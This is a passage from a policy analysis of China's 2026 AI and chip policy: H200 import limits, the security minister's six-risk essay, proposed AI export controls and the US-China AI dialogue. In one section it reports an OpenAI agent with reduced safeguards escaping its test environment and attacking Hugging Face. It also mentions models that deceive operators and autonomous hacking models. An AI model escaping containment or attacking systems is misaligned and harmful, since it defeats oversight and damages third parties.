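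The timing does not settle whether Lutnick's remarks prompted the guidance either, because he was explaining a decision Washington had just announced. That decision allowed Chinese companies to place new H20 orders, so officials who disliked the chip had a reason to act that week whatever Lutnick said. Bloomberg had also reported in September 2024, ten months before the interview, that Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the H20. The remarks therefore did not start the guidance, though they may have made it stricter or brought it forward.

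The motive Lutnick revealed may have mattered more than his tone. The suspicious leader in the earlier worked example starts out 90% sure that Washington wants containment. Suppose Lutnick's explanation convinced this leader that a hostile Washington would relax its rules 70% of the time, to keep China dependent, and that a Washington with narrower aims would do so 60% of the time. The relaxation would then raise the leader's belief in containment slightly, to 91%, instead of lowering it. An official who wanted to buy the chips could no longer dismiss the talk of dependence as suspicion, since the American minister in charge of export controls had stated that aim on television.

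The episode supports one part of the hardening claim, that hostile statements help advocates of self-reliance, but it doesn't show that advocates of cooperation on AI risk lost anything. Li Qiang's call for global AI governance came in the same month as the interview, and the safety framework from bodies under the CAC followed in September. The CAC could steer companies away from American chips while its technical staff borrowed foreign ideas about AI risk.

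### A better chip, still mostly refused

The H200 was a much better offer than the H20. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says Chinese chips had yet to match some of its capabilities. Beijing restricted purchases anyway. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was in Beijing during the May 2026 summit, but his visit brought no large sales. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees US export controls, told Congress on 14 July that H200 exports to China had been "minimal".

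Washington may have caused some of the delay, because licensing took time. But Kessler had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. By the summer, Beijing's limits were tighter than Washington's.

Beijing then partly relented. In July, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s. The companies would have to explain why Chinese chips would not meet their needs, according to Feng (2026) in *Game-changer?*. The Information reported that approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. Officials wanted companies to use the H200s to train models and to favour Chinese processors for inference (running trained models).

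ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by mid-August, although the United States had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each. Beijing wanted the rest kept outside the mainland to help Chinese chipmakers grow, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. Companies could send those chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs system. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the same arrangement.

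Analysts Feng cites call the policy a "middle-ground solution" that would ease a shortage of chips for training while domestic chipmakers improved their products. It could be a bargain in which AI companies got some Nvidia chips and Huawei, the leading Chinese chipmaker, kept most of the market for inference, or it could equally be a single plan by leaders who wanted both better models and less dependence on foreign chips. Reuters asked the NDRC and MIIT about the imports in November and received no answer. Its questions suggest that it thought the two agencies were involved, but not that either one issues the licences.

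By then, two people told Reuters, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's reported sales. The company reported selling $2.4 billion of this family of chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and Kessler had called earlier exports minimal. If that money had paid for 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, but a server with eight of them had sold for roughly $300,000 in mainland China a year earlier. Nvidia or its partners may have moved many of the chips to Hong Kong before recording a sale, or the true number may be smaller.

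### What the companies wanted

Chinese AI companies wanted more American chips than either government would let them have. By the end of October 2026, sellers in the unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards with a combined list price of over $35 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). The RTX Pro 5500 is a weaker Nvidia product that US rules allow.

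These orders probably exaggerate demand. *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia might fill only 5% to 10% of them, and a buyer who expects to receive a tenth of an order has reason to ask for more. Even so, companies that had lost interest in Nvidia would not have placed such large orders.

Official discouragement had not driven Nvidia out of the Chinese market. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an estimate by Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, that Nvidia still had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025. In 2026, companies still preferred foreign chips, as they had before the controls, but they now had to justify the purchases to officials.

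### Why relief did not undo the effects of pressure

One explanation is that Washington relaxed its rules after Chinese companies and investors had already gained a financial stake in self-reliance. ChinaTechNews.com's *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reports that by the time Trump agreed to H200 sales, Beijing had switched to encouraging the use of domestic chips. Huawei, its suppliers and the state funds that had invested in them would all lose if Nvidia returned on a large scale. The order to keep most H200s outside the mainland fits this explanation well, because its reported purpose was to help Chinese chipmakers.

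But those chipmakers already had more orders than they could fill. SMIC was running at 98% of capacity in November 2026, and buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips, according to an analyst whom Kok and colleagues interviewed. Imports would therefore take few sales from them in the short run. They could hurt domestic chipmakers later, because Chinese engineers who keep writing programs for Nvidia's software will have less reason to switch when domestic chips become plentiful. There is also no direct evidence that chipmakers lobbied for the restrictions, so officials may have protected the industry without being asked.

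A second explanation is that Beijing objected to the terms of the relief. Washington first offered a deliberately weakened chip and planned to take 15% of the revenue, and Lutnick described the aim as addiction. The later offer came with security conditions and a 25% tariff, charged when the Taiwan-made chips entered the United States on their way to China. Chinese officials could reasonably see both offers as ways to keep their companies dependent on US chips and make them pay for it.

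The terms, however, do not seem to have been the main obstacle. Beijing restricted the H200 for about six months even though it was a better chip, then admitted a few even though the tariff and the American conditions had not become more generous. Feng quotes a Shanghai lawyer, Shi Shenchang, who says Beijing relented because domestic chips were unlikely to fill the gap in computing power soon.

Even as Washington relaxed its rules, it could still withdraw permission for chip sales at any time, and it had blocked and unblocked the H20 within three months. A company that builds a data centre around one kind of chip needs spare parts, more chips and software for years. Chinese planners would worry about a supplier this unpredictable even if they thought its government was friendly. Relief that Washington can easily reverse may therefore do little to weaken the case for self-reliance.

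The third possibility is that Beijing would have favoured domestic chips anyway. It set targets for them in 2015 and was discouraging purchases of the H20 in 2024, before the ban and the reversal, so neither the relief nor Lutnick can have caused those decisions. But an old preference does not explain why officials became willing to turn good chips away. Huang says Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the US controls. He had an interest in blaming the controls for his company's losses, but Nvidia clearly sold far more freely in China before them, even with the 2015 targets in place.

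The evidence best fits the view that Beijing had long preferred Chinese chips and became more willing to act on that preference. The US controls gave officials a reason to accept worse chips in exchange for secure supplies, and by 2025 Chinese chips had improved enough to make this practical. Lutnick's remarks and the terms of the sales then made the American offer easier to refuse. Beijing still admitted some H200s in 2026 because it was short of training capacity, but it did so through import licences, which left officials with the final decision.

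The relaxation is a limited test of whether the effects of US pressure can reverse, because Washington eased its rules for only some chips, kept most other controls and never offered stable access. It also does not show how relief would affect Chinese safety researchers. There is little reason to expect chip sales to strengthen them, since the sales give them no new partners and no dialogue to run.

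### The position at the end of 2026

On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping the H200's family of chips to China. She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reported that Huang had resigned the week before over allegations that included an affair with an alleged Chinese spy, and that Nvidia's sales to China were under closer scrutiny as a result. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

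Huang returned on 23 November, but the board had set up a committee to oversee national security risks and compliance with export controls. Kok and colleagues expect his return to bring Chinese companies little relief, partly because a new American rule had also restricted their use of chips in foreign data centres. They say domestic chips, once these companies' back-up plan, are becoming a priority. Tan Kong Yam, an economist in Singapore, told them that China "cannot depend on the goodwill of individual American corporate leaders".

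Chinese officials who had warned against relying on Nvidia could now point out that its H200 deliveries had stopped after about four months. Their opponents could answer that Beijing had kept most of the chips out while Nvidia was still willing to sell them.

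## American hacking-capable models and the state security ministry in 2026

In April 2026, while Chinese officials were deciding how many Nvidia chips to admit, Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos, a new kind of American model that could find and exploit software flaws on its own. By September, China's minister of state security had named it in print as a sign of growing danger to the country's infrastructure. The Ministry of State Security (MSS) became much more visible in AI policy that year, but the commerce ministry led work on new restrictions on Chinese AI.

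### Models that can find software flaws

An attacker who knows of a flaw in a widely used program can often break into any computer that runs it. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, Li Yan (2026) writes that the AI model Mythos showed outstanding ability in programming and cybersecurity. Li is a director at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank that foreign specialists usually link to the MSS. Li thinks the breakthrough and the power it gives a few technology giants may sharpen competition between countries, but also sees a constructive role for China.

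Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" at a cybersecurity conference in June and said China needed its own system for attack and defence, according to Trivium China's *Zhou Hongyi pitches a "Chinese Mythos"* (2026). He was also promoting his own company's product.

Chinese users had no official access to these models because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI supports customers in mainland China. The US government also briefly imposed limits in June, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026). On 2 June, the Trump administration asked American companies to submit new models for 30 days of voluntary testing before release, to see how well the models could exploit software flaws. Anthropic then released Fable, reportedly a safer version of Mythos, without submitting it. The Commerce Department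 responded by barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model. It lifted the ban after about three weeks of talks with the company.

The ban was a weak case of hostility towards China, since it also covered Britons and Canadians, and Chinese users had no official access to lose. But it showed officials in Beijing that Washington considered a commercial model too dangerous for any foreigner to use. That would have given very strong support to any Chinese security official who wanted to raise the alarm about Mythos.

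### The warning about relay services

Chinese developers used the American models anyway, by paying "relay services", intermediaries that offer access to many Chinese and foreign models through a single connection. On 8 June, the Ministry of State Security warned about these services on its WeChat account (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*). The ministry said some operators lacked proper qualifications and kept users' data on their servers without adequate encryption, where others could steal or sell it. It advised developers to choose authorised platforms.

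The advice was sensible, and many Western security agencies would give the same. The ministry acknowledged that some relay services were legitimate, and it announced no ban or penalty. The notice is evidence that the ministry was now advising ordinary software developers about AI, but not that it had gained new powers over them.

American policy helped create the problem. Chinese developers went to the grey market because American models were better at writing code and their makers would not sell to them directly. This restriction gave a Chinese security agency a role, but loosening restrictions has had a similar effect. When Washington relaxed its rules on the H20 chip, the CAC gained a say over purchases.

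Chinese rules contributed too. An American model that gave uncensored answers about politics would probably have failed the CAC's review of public chatbots. Even if Anthropic had wanted Chinese customers, many would still have needed a relay.

The warning could also make some safety research harder. A Chinese scientist who wants to test whether an American model deceives its users may have no other way to reach it. The MSS notice did not mention research, but a cautious university could still forbid such tests because of it.

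### Chen Yixin's six risks

On 13 September, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published a long essay on AI in *China Cyberspace*, the CAC's journal. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) translates its title as a call to build a comprehensive AI security barrier and promote the technology's healthy and orderly development. Chen lists six risks, which the finance site JRJ reprinted in Chinese.

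| Order | Risk | What Chen describes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Political security | Hostile forces use fake videos, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict |
| 2 | Cyberattack | Models find software flaws in bulk and link them into attacks on critical infrastructure |
| 3 | Espionage and leaks | Foreign agencies collect data with AI, and careless Chinese users give sensitive data to foreign products |
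| 4 | Technological monopoly | Countries with a lead in AI withhold technology in the name of national security |
| 5 | Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and biased decisions outpace the law |
| 6 | Warfare | AI speeds up intelligence and targeting, as in the conflict of the United States and Israel with Iran |

Chen says that more than 500 million people in China were using AI products by June, and he warns first that "hostile forces" could use the technology to turn them against the Party. Putting this warning first follows the overall national security concept, in which political security is the "fundamental task". The *People's Daily* first used a version of "hostile forces" in 1948, according to Lingua Sinica, a site that studies Chinese political language.

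Chen also invokes the doctrine by name. In the opening paragraph, which Caixin published, he tells officials to carry it out unwaveringly and to use "high-level security" to promote AI development. He then goes through Xi's instructions on the subject, which in Cowhig's English translation (2026) include self-reliance and the state-directed mobilisation of national resources, with innovation as the "primary driving force" and security as the baseline. Even the head of the intelligence service therefore starts from the position that China must develop AI quickly, and arguing for a slowdown would have put him at odds with Xi.

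Chen's six risks do not include loss of human control, the danger that most concerns Andrew Yao and his colleagues. The closest is the fifth, that automated decisions make it hard to know who is responsible. Chen attributes the first four mainly to hostile or foreign actors, and his example for the sixth is an American war. Only the fifth is a danger that China would clearly face if it had no enemies.

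Under the second risk, Chen says two American models, Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, mark a new phase in which AI fights AI. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, points out that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. Chen also did not discuss China's own cyber operations, which Beijing routinely denies. A few days earlier, Anthropic had reported that a Chinese-speaking group was using Claude to look for software flaws. The group included two people Anthropic identified as undergraduates at a university in Hunan.

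The official English account, China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), omits both names and reports Chen as saying only that "some countries and organizations" can now find flaws and carry out sophisticated attacks. The newspaper may simply have shortened the passage, but its editors also had a diplomatic reason to omit the names for foreign readers, because Xi was about to meet Trump in the United States.

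The fourth risk is effectively a complaint about American policy. Chen accuses "relevant countries" of using trade blacklists, technology controls, industry standards and closed-source products to hold others back. According to Xinhua, Xi had already urged governments in July to oppose stretching the idea of national security in AI, so Chen was repeating the leader's position. But Chen did something similar in his own essay by treating everything from biased algorithms to chatbot users as a matter of national security.

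### What had changed since the earlier essays

Chen writes regularly for the CAC's journal, so the essay is weaker evidence of a new role than it may seem to a foreign reader. Jiang Chenglong (2025), in *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats*, describes an earlier essay that Chen published there in September 2025, seven months before Anthropic disclosed Mythos. Liu, in *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure*, describes another, probably from 2023, in which Chen warned of cyberattacks, data leaks and "cognitive warfare" using AI.

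Chen's views on self-reliance are older still. Before he became minister, he wrote a study of Xi's security doctrine that recommended greater technological self-reliance and better ways to counter sanctions. He was then a senior official at the Party commission that oversees the police and courts. He wrote the study before the Party congress of October 2022, so his ideas predate that month's chip controls, although the earlier measures against Huawei may have prompted them.

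The MSS had also been seeking public attention for years. According to China Leadership Monitor, counter-espionage became a prominent part of official rhetoric under Xi. The ministry already warned citizens about foreign spies, so it was always likely to warn them about foreign chatbots once hundreds of millions of people were using AI.

The minister paid more attention to AI in 2026. In April he published a survey of threats in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal. Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) lists its six categories as foreign-backed subversion, coercion by a hegemonic power, separatism, terrorism, espionage and the technology contest among great powers. The survey discussed AI mainly in terms of its military uses, which MLex, a regulatory news service, reported as a key front in that contest. Five months later, Chen published an essay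 devoted to AI.

His complaint about foreign suppression also moved down. In 2025, he called the suppression of China's cyber industry the greatest external risk to its cybersecurity. In 2026, American models that can hack came second, and a similar complaint about monopoly came fourth. If American hostility had been the main reason the MSS moved into AI policy, the complaint would probably have stayed near the top. The comparison is rough, because the two essays covered different subjects and Washington had relaxed some chip rules in between.

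### Chen's remedies and the scientists'

Chen's remedies would mostly strengthen the state at home. According to China Daily, he called for closer coordination among departments, stronger security reviews, and a platform to monitor AI risks and warn of them early. He also wanted more research on chips, software and the basic principles of AI, and faster work on AI laws. He did not say which agency should run the platform.

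Chinese scientists have proposed some of the same things. When leading experts launched CnAISDA in 2025, they asked for early warning thresholds too, but for AI that could endanger humanity as a whole. Zhao Chunjiang, an engineer on a national advisory committee for AI, proposed a five-layer technical defence at the same conference where Zhou spoke. Guangming Online's report (2026) on Zhao's proposal covers such matters as red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and control over what AI agents have permission to do. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running programs or sending messages.)

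Both kinds of proposal involve monitoring, but for different purposes. An MSS officer would want to know who is using a model against China, while a scientist such as Yao would want to know what the model itself might do, even with friendly users. One platform could serve both purposes, but whoever ran it would decide which tests came first and who saw the results.

Chen and CnAISDA's founders differ more on foreign contact. Chen ended with an appeal for "a fair and open international AI rules system", technological exchange and the sharing of results, which is a demand for access to technology. China Daily does not report him proposing joint tests of dangerous models or shared information about accidents, both of which CnAISDA's founders and their foreign partners have discussed for years.

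Other officials have tried to combine the two positions. Zhang Hongshi, who heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, wrote in the *People's Daily* on 1 December that countries should work together on risk assessment, safety testing and emergency response, and share information about risks. The article, which the website of *Qiushi* reprinted, makes China's participation conditional on protecting its national security and development interests. If officials adopted this condition, somebody would have to judge whether each exchange met it, and the MSS would be an obvious candidate.

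The MSS stressed the danger from enemies, while the CAC, more like the scientists, stressed the danger from AI systems themselves. On 1 September a CAC official presented a separate list of five AI risks, according to Jiemian's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). The day after Chen's essay appeared, the CAC published an updated AI governance framework as National Cybersecurity Week began. Martin reports that it concentrates on autonomous agents and robots and treats loss of control as a core risk. The framework is non-binding guidance, but the CAC also decides which models the public can use.

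### From the July talks to the October list

Chinese officials were meanwhile deciding what to do about China's own models. Companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their models' "weights", the numbers set during training. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model, change it and remove its safeguards, and the company cannot take the weights back.

On 7 July, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) to discuss export controls on closed and open models. According to FDD's summary, officials considered simple licences for weaker models and much closer monitoring of stronger ones. They also discussed tougher criminal penalties for "distillation", training a new model on an existing model's answers. American companies had accused Chinese companies of distillation.

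Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, said on one of the firm's podcasts later that month that the ministry had to balance the commercial success of Chinese models against cybersecurity and control over valuable technology. Chinese companies had won customers around the world because their models were cheap and freely adaptable, and Schaefer thought a permanent export ban would give up this advantage. But if a Chinese model helped somebody attack another country, it would cause a diplomatic crisis, and an attack on China would be worse.

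The ministry published its proposal with the science ministry, MOST, on 16 October. The proposal would add 40 technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine. It would ban exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

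The export bans on AI are fairly narrow. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says they cover the core technology of large models trained on China's most sensitive data, and of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. The ministries would also ban exports of designs for AI chips that closely pack or stack several pieces of silicon.

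For most other AI technology, the proposal was milder than the July reports had suggested. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The proposal exempted technology that companies had already made public, and the ministries promised simpler licensing for open-source exports.

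The draft also contains a registration requirement. A consultant cited in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) said it would apply immediately, even to exports already under way. The ministries invited comments on the draft until 15 November and planned to announce a final version afterwards.

A foreign safety institute could still send questions to a Chinese model over the internet and study the answers. But the Chinese developer might need a licence to give the institute a copy of an unreleased model, which would allow much deeper tests. Schaefer doubted that the commerce ministry could handle such requests well. The ministry is slow to approve exports, including those of rare earths, and has no expertise in judging whether a model is safe. It would have to rely on tests done by others, possibly the laboratories in CnAISDA or the technical bodies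 under the CAC.

### How much Beijing copied from Washington

The rules discussed in July have less in common with the American controls on Anthropic's models than FDD's word "mirroring" suggests.

| | US controls, June 2026 | Chinese proposal, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Commerce Department | Commerce ministry and MOST |
| Target | Two products of one company | 23 kinds of AI technology |
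| Foreigners using a model online | Barred | Allowed |
| Main concern | Hacking ability | Loss of core technology, misuse |
| Outcome | Lifted after about three weeks | Draft open for comment until 15 November |

Washington tried to stop foreigners from using a model, while Beijing would let them use Chinese models but limit who could obtain the technology behind them. This difference follows from the two industries' business models. Anthropic does not release its models' weights, so the US government could restrict only their use.

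Beijing also used its existing export list, which Schaefer recalls officials had used to obstruct a forced sale of TikTok. Only the proposals about chips resemble American policy. In July, Chinese officials reportedly discussed stopping foreign factories from making chips designed by Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance. Washington had cut Huawei off from such factories in 2020, for the opposite purpose.

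Washington moved towards Beijing's practice of checking AI models before release. China has required companies to register public AI services since 2023, a system that Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) describes as a release gate. The American order of June asked only for voluntary tests. The Chinese review has so far focused mainly on political content, but officials could add tests of hacking ability. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a set of imagined scenarios, Beijing adds such tests after a Chinese company releases a worryingly capable model.

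The justifications had the most in common. Chinese officials said the October controls were necessary for national security and to prevent "misuse and abuse" of technology (Chan 2026, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*). Five weeks earlier, Chen had accused other countries of restricting technology in the name of national security.

### Which agencies wanted openness?

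Public accounts place the commerce ministry, which led the talks, and MOST, which issued the draft with it, on the side of control. None identifies an agency that argued against the commerce ministry, so any division has to be inferred from what each agency says and what it would lose.

The development agencies had the most to lose from strict limits. The State Council's AI+ plan, which the NDRC helps coordinate, promotes open-source technology as part of China's cooperation with other countries, and in 2025 MIIT had promised to support open-source platforms. Xi called for open-source development in July. Chinese companies also had a commercial interest in it.

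The MSS saw both benefits and risks in open AI. Chen criticised closed-source ecosystems and praised open sharing, but he also warned that popular open-source agents, which Chinese users nickname "lobsters", could let outsiders take over a device or steal personal data. These positions are consistent if the aim is for foreign technology to enter China freely while Chinese data stays there.

The mild October draft may mean that advocates of openness won an argument between July and October. But the July reports described options under discussion, so the ministry may never have intended to adopt the harshest ones. Either way, the MSS did not issue the draft and has no published role in enforcing the proposed rules. Judging by signs outsiders can check, such as mandates and signatures, the MSS became more vocal on AI policy in 2026 but gained little authority over it.

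### Could the security agencies support cooperation?

Contrary to the hardening claim, a gain for the security agencies may not be a loss for cooperation on the risks from cyberattacks and autonomous agents, because the agencies themselves take those risks seriously. AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) quotes Kevin Xu, a technology investor, who says the effect of unsupervised AI agents on cybersecurity "would rank very high" among Beijing's concerns. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told AFP that high-profile incidents and the speed of progress had moved AI up the government's list of priorities.

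Some of those incidents had nothing to do with national rivalry. Schaefer describes a test in which OpenAI reduced the safeguards on a new agent, which then escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an American website where developers share models. Hugging Face tried to investigate with American commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish a victim from an attacker and blocked the work, so the company used GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu.

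A security agency would also be a more powerful sponsor than any the scientists have had so far. Yao and Xue Lan can persuade foreigners that China is serious, but they cannot order a ministry to do anything. If the MSS told Xi that China needed an agreement with Washington on autonomous cyberattacks, it would be hard to accuse its minister of being naive about the United States. As a loose precedent, some of the Soviet officials who favoured better relations with the West in the early 1980s came from the KGB.

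But there is little sign that the MSS wants this role. Chen treated AI-driven hacking as something foreigners might do to China, and he proposed reviews, monitoring and Chinese chips as remedies. The ministry also has a conflict of interest. Intelligence services use software flaws to spy, so an agreement to report every serious flaw that AI finds would deprive the MSS of some of its tools. American agencies would face the same problem.

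The same incident can support either attitude. In September, a few programmers in California said they had used AI to build a worm, a program that spreads by itself, which could have taken over millions of accounts on WeChat, China's main messaging app. An MSS officer could report this as proof that Americans can now attack Chinese society cheaply, while an official who wanted cooperation could use it to argue for a fast, reliable way for foreigners to warn Chinese companies about security flaws.

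Security agencies may also support only cooperation that suits them. Exchanging warnings about criminal attacks would require the MSS to give up little, and its officers could take part. Joint research on how models deceive their operators requires engineers from both countries to discuss unreleased systems, the sort of contact counter-intelligence officers are meant to prevent. Support from security agencies could therefore produce a narrow channel between governments while making scientists' own exchanges harder.

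### The effect of the technology and the effect of hostility

Mythos would probably have alarmed Beijing even if relations with Washington had been good. America's allies face the same technology without fearing American hostility, and they have voiced similar concerns. In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that advanced models could reshape cyber operations within months, in wording close to Chen's second risk.

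A government's relations with the United States affect how it can respond to alarm about hacking-capable American models. Britain can hope to get early access to a model and repair its systems before attackers use the same abilities. China cannot count on this, so its officials have more reason to want a Chinese equivalent and Chinese chips to run it on. Jia Zijian, who founded an AI company in Singapore, told AFP that if either China or the United States could break the other's most important codes, the weaker country would feel exposed. Friendly countries could reduce that fear by sharing what they knew.

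US hostility also explains the fourth risk in Chen's essay much better than the technology does, because that risk is a complaint about American policy. Hostility explains less about the October export list. Schaefer traces the commerce ministry's interest to Meta's purchase of Manus, which showed Chinese regulators that they had few ways to stop valuable technology from leaving the country. Chinese analysts quoted by Global Times say China once mainly imported technology and now exports it too, so it needs to update the list regularly. Both explanations are about protecting valuable technology, as are most of the controls on DeepSeek's engineers.

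The timing fits this reading. Beijing published the list during a trade truce, a few weeks after Xi had visited the United States. The commerce ministry called it routine and aimed at no particular country, but any government would say that, and Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, thought the list showed how fragile the truce was. Still, the preparation had begun by early July, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions over distillation only later that month, so his threat cannot have started it.

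Sun Chenghao, a specialist on international security at Tsinghua, described both influences to AFP. He thought the two governments were developing "a more realistic and shared understanding" of the risks, which made cooperation more urgent, but he said Beijing worried that Washington would use "security" as a tool to restrict China's technology. Neither government was ready to slow down. When reporters asked Trump about calls from American laboratories for a coordinated slowdown, he said he wanted to keep America's lead, and Beijing also dismissed such calls from the United States, according to Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*.

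## The 2026 summits and the new AI dialogue

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The United States kept most of its chip controls throughout, and a new one took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Xi endorsed the talks despite this pressure. When officials discussed the details in New York, He Lifeng, the vice premier who handles trade with the United States, led the Chinese side, and no security agency visibly took part.

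### The May summit

Trump visited Beijing on 14 and 15 May. A week earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly leading the American preparations for AI talks, according to the website AESOP Academy (2026). Beijing had not named his counterpart, but Liao Min, a vice finance minister, had joined the preliminary discussions. The proposed agenda covered models that behave unpredictably, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of powerful open models by groups other than governments.

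China announced the dialogue after the visit, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Bessent described a narrower purpose, telling CNBC that the two countries would work out "best practices" to keep such groups from obtaining the models, Semafor reported. This aim was awkward for Beijing because leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download.

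Some Americans thought the talks could backfire. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls for the Biden administration, told Politico that China saw Washington's wish to talk as a chance to win concessions and catch up in AI. According to Domino Theory, a news site, he recommended narrow safety talks and tighter export controls. A larger American lead would give Washington time to settle its own AI rules, which it could then press China to adopt.

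Preparations were slow. In late July, Quartz (2026) cited a Reuters report that the first official AI talks under Trump would take place in September, with Bessent leading the American delegation. The two governments had still not settled the agenda or the other participants.

### Xi's speech in Shanghai

That month Xi gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first in-person appearance there. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* collects comments from specialists, who disagreed about how much his views on AI risk had changed.

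Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS says the speech was Xi's first known mention of "loss of control" as a risk of AI in particular. In January, he had raised loss of control at a Politburo session on future technologies in general. In the speech, he also distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones, which may mean that he worries about flaws in the models themselves as well as about how people use them. But Arcesati doubts that Chinese leaders share the main fears of foreign safety researchers. An essay in the Party's leading theoretical journal, published the day before the speech, treated human control more broadly, as preserving human judgement and power.

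Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, noted that leaders used to mention AI safety near the end of a speech or in a list of other topics, but Xi gave it a prominent place and called for an early warning system. Lu thinks this changed because Chinese models had nearly caught up with the best American ones. While they lagged, officials saw dangerous models as a distant problem. Now China wants to lead the world on AI, so it has to show that it takes other countries' concerns seriously. This explanation does not depend on whether the US is hostile or friendly, and it fits the Carnegie Endowment's finding that Beijing regulates more when it feels technologically strong.

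Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects the speech to lead to more testing of models before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish. She also took Xi's support for open-source AI as a sign that Beijing was not ready to give up the foreign customers that open-source models attract. If she is right about testing, the CAC would probably gain the most, since it already reviews models before the public can use them.

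Xinhua reported that Xi also urged governments to oppose stretching national security in AI. The obvious target was the United States, which justifies its chip controls on national security grounds. But Xi's own doctrine lists AI as a field of national security, so he evidently did not apply this objection to China.

Such complaints reflect the suspicion, which Sun Chenghao described to AFP, that Washington will use "security" to restrict China's development. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "security" and "safety", so an official in Beijing who distrusts Washington can present an American proposal for safety talks as part of the same effort as the export controls.

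### An organisation without the United States

China used the conference to launch the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, without the United States. In the same week, the CAC published an initiative on the international governance of AI agents, and the NDRC published a plan for cooperation on AI development. Both agencies deal mainly with domestic policy, but each gained an international programme that did not depend on relations with Washington.

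Schaefer describes the organisation as a way for China to compete with the United States over global AI governance and draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. She thinks it could appeal to governments that cannot afford the best American models and do not want to follow rules they had no part in writing. But earlier Chinese attempts to found such bodies have had little success, and she wants to see a broader range of countries join before she calls this one a success.

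Johanna Costigan of DigiChina also thinks developing countries were Beijing's real audience. Xi told the conference that AI should not erode the "cultural uniqueness of other nations", a line meant for those countries, though officials in Washington were likely to dismiss it. Costigan doubts that China would apply the principle to Taiwan, which is building its own language model to depend less on Chinese ones.

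For Chinese scientists who worry about loss of control, the organisation is a poor substitute for talks with the United States. Most of its likely members have no frontier AI companies, so they have no unreleased models to test and few incidents to report. They will probably care more about access to computing power and cheap models, which the development agencies handle.

### The September agreements

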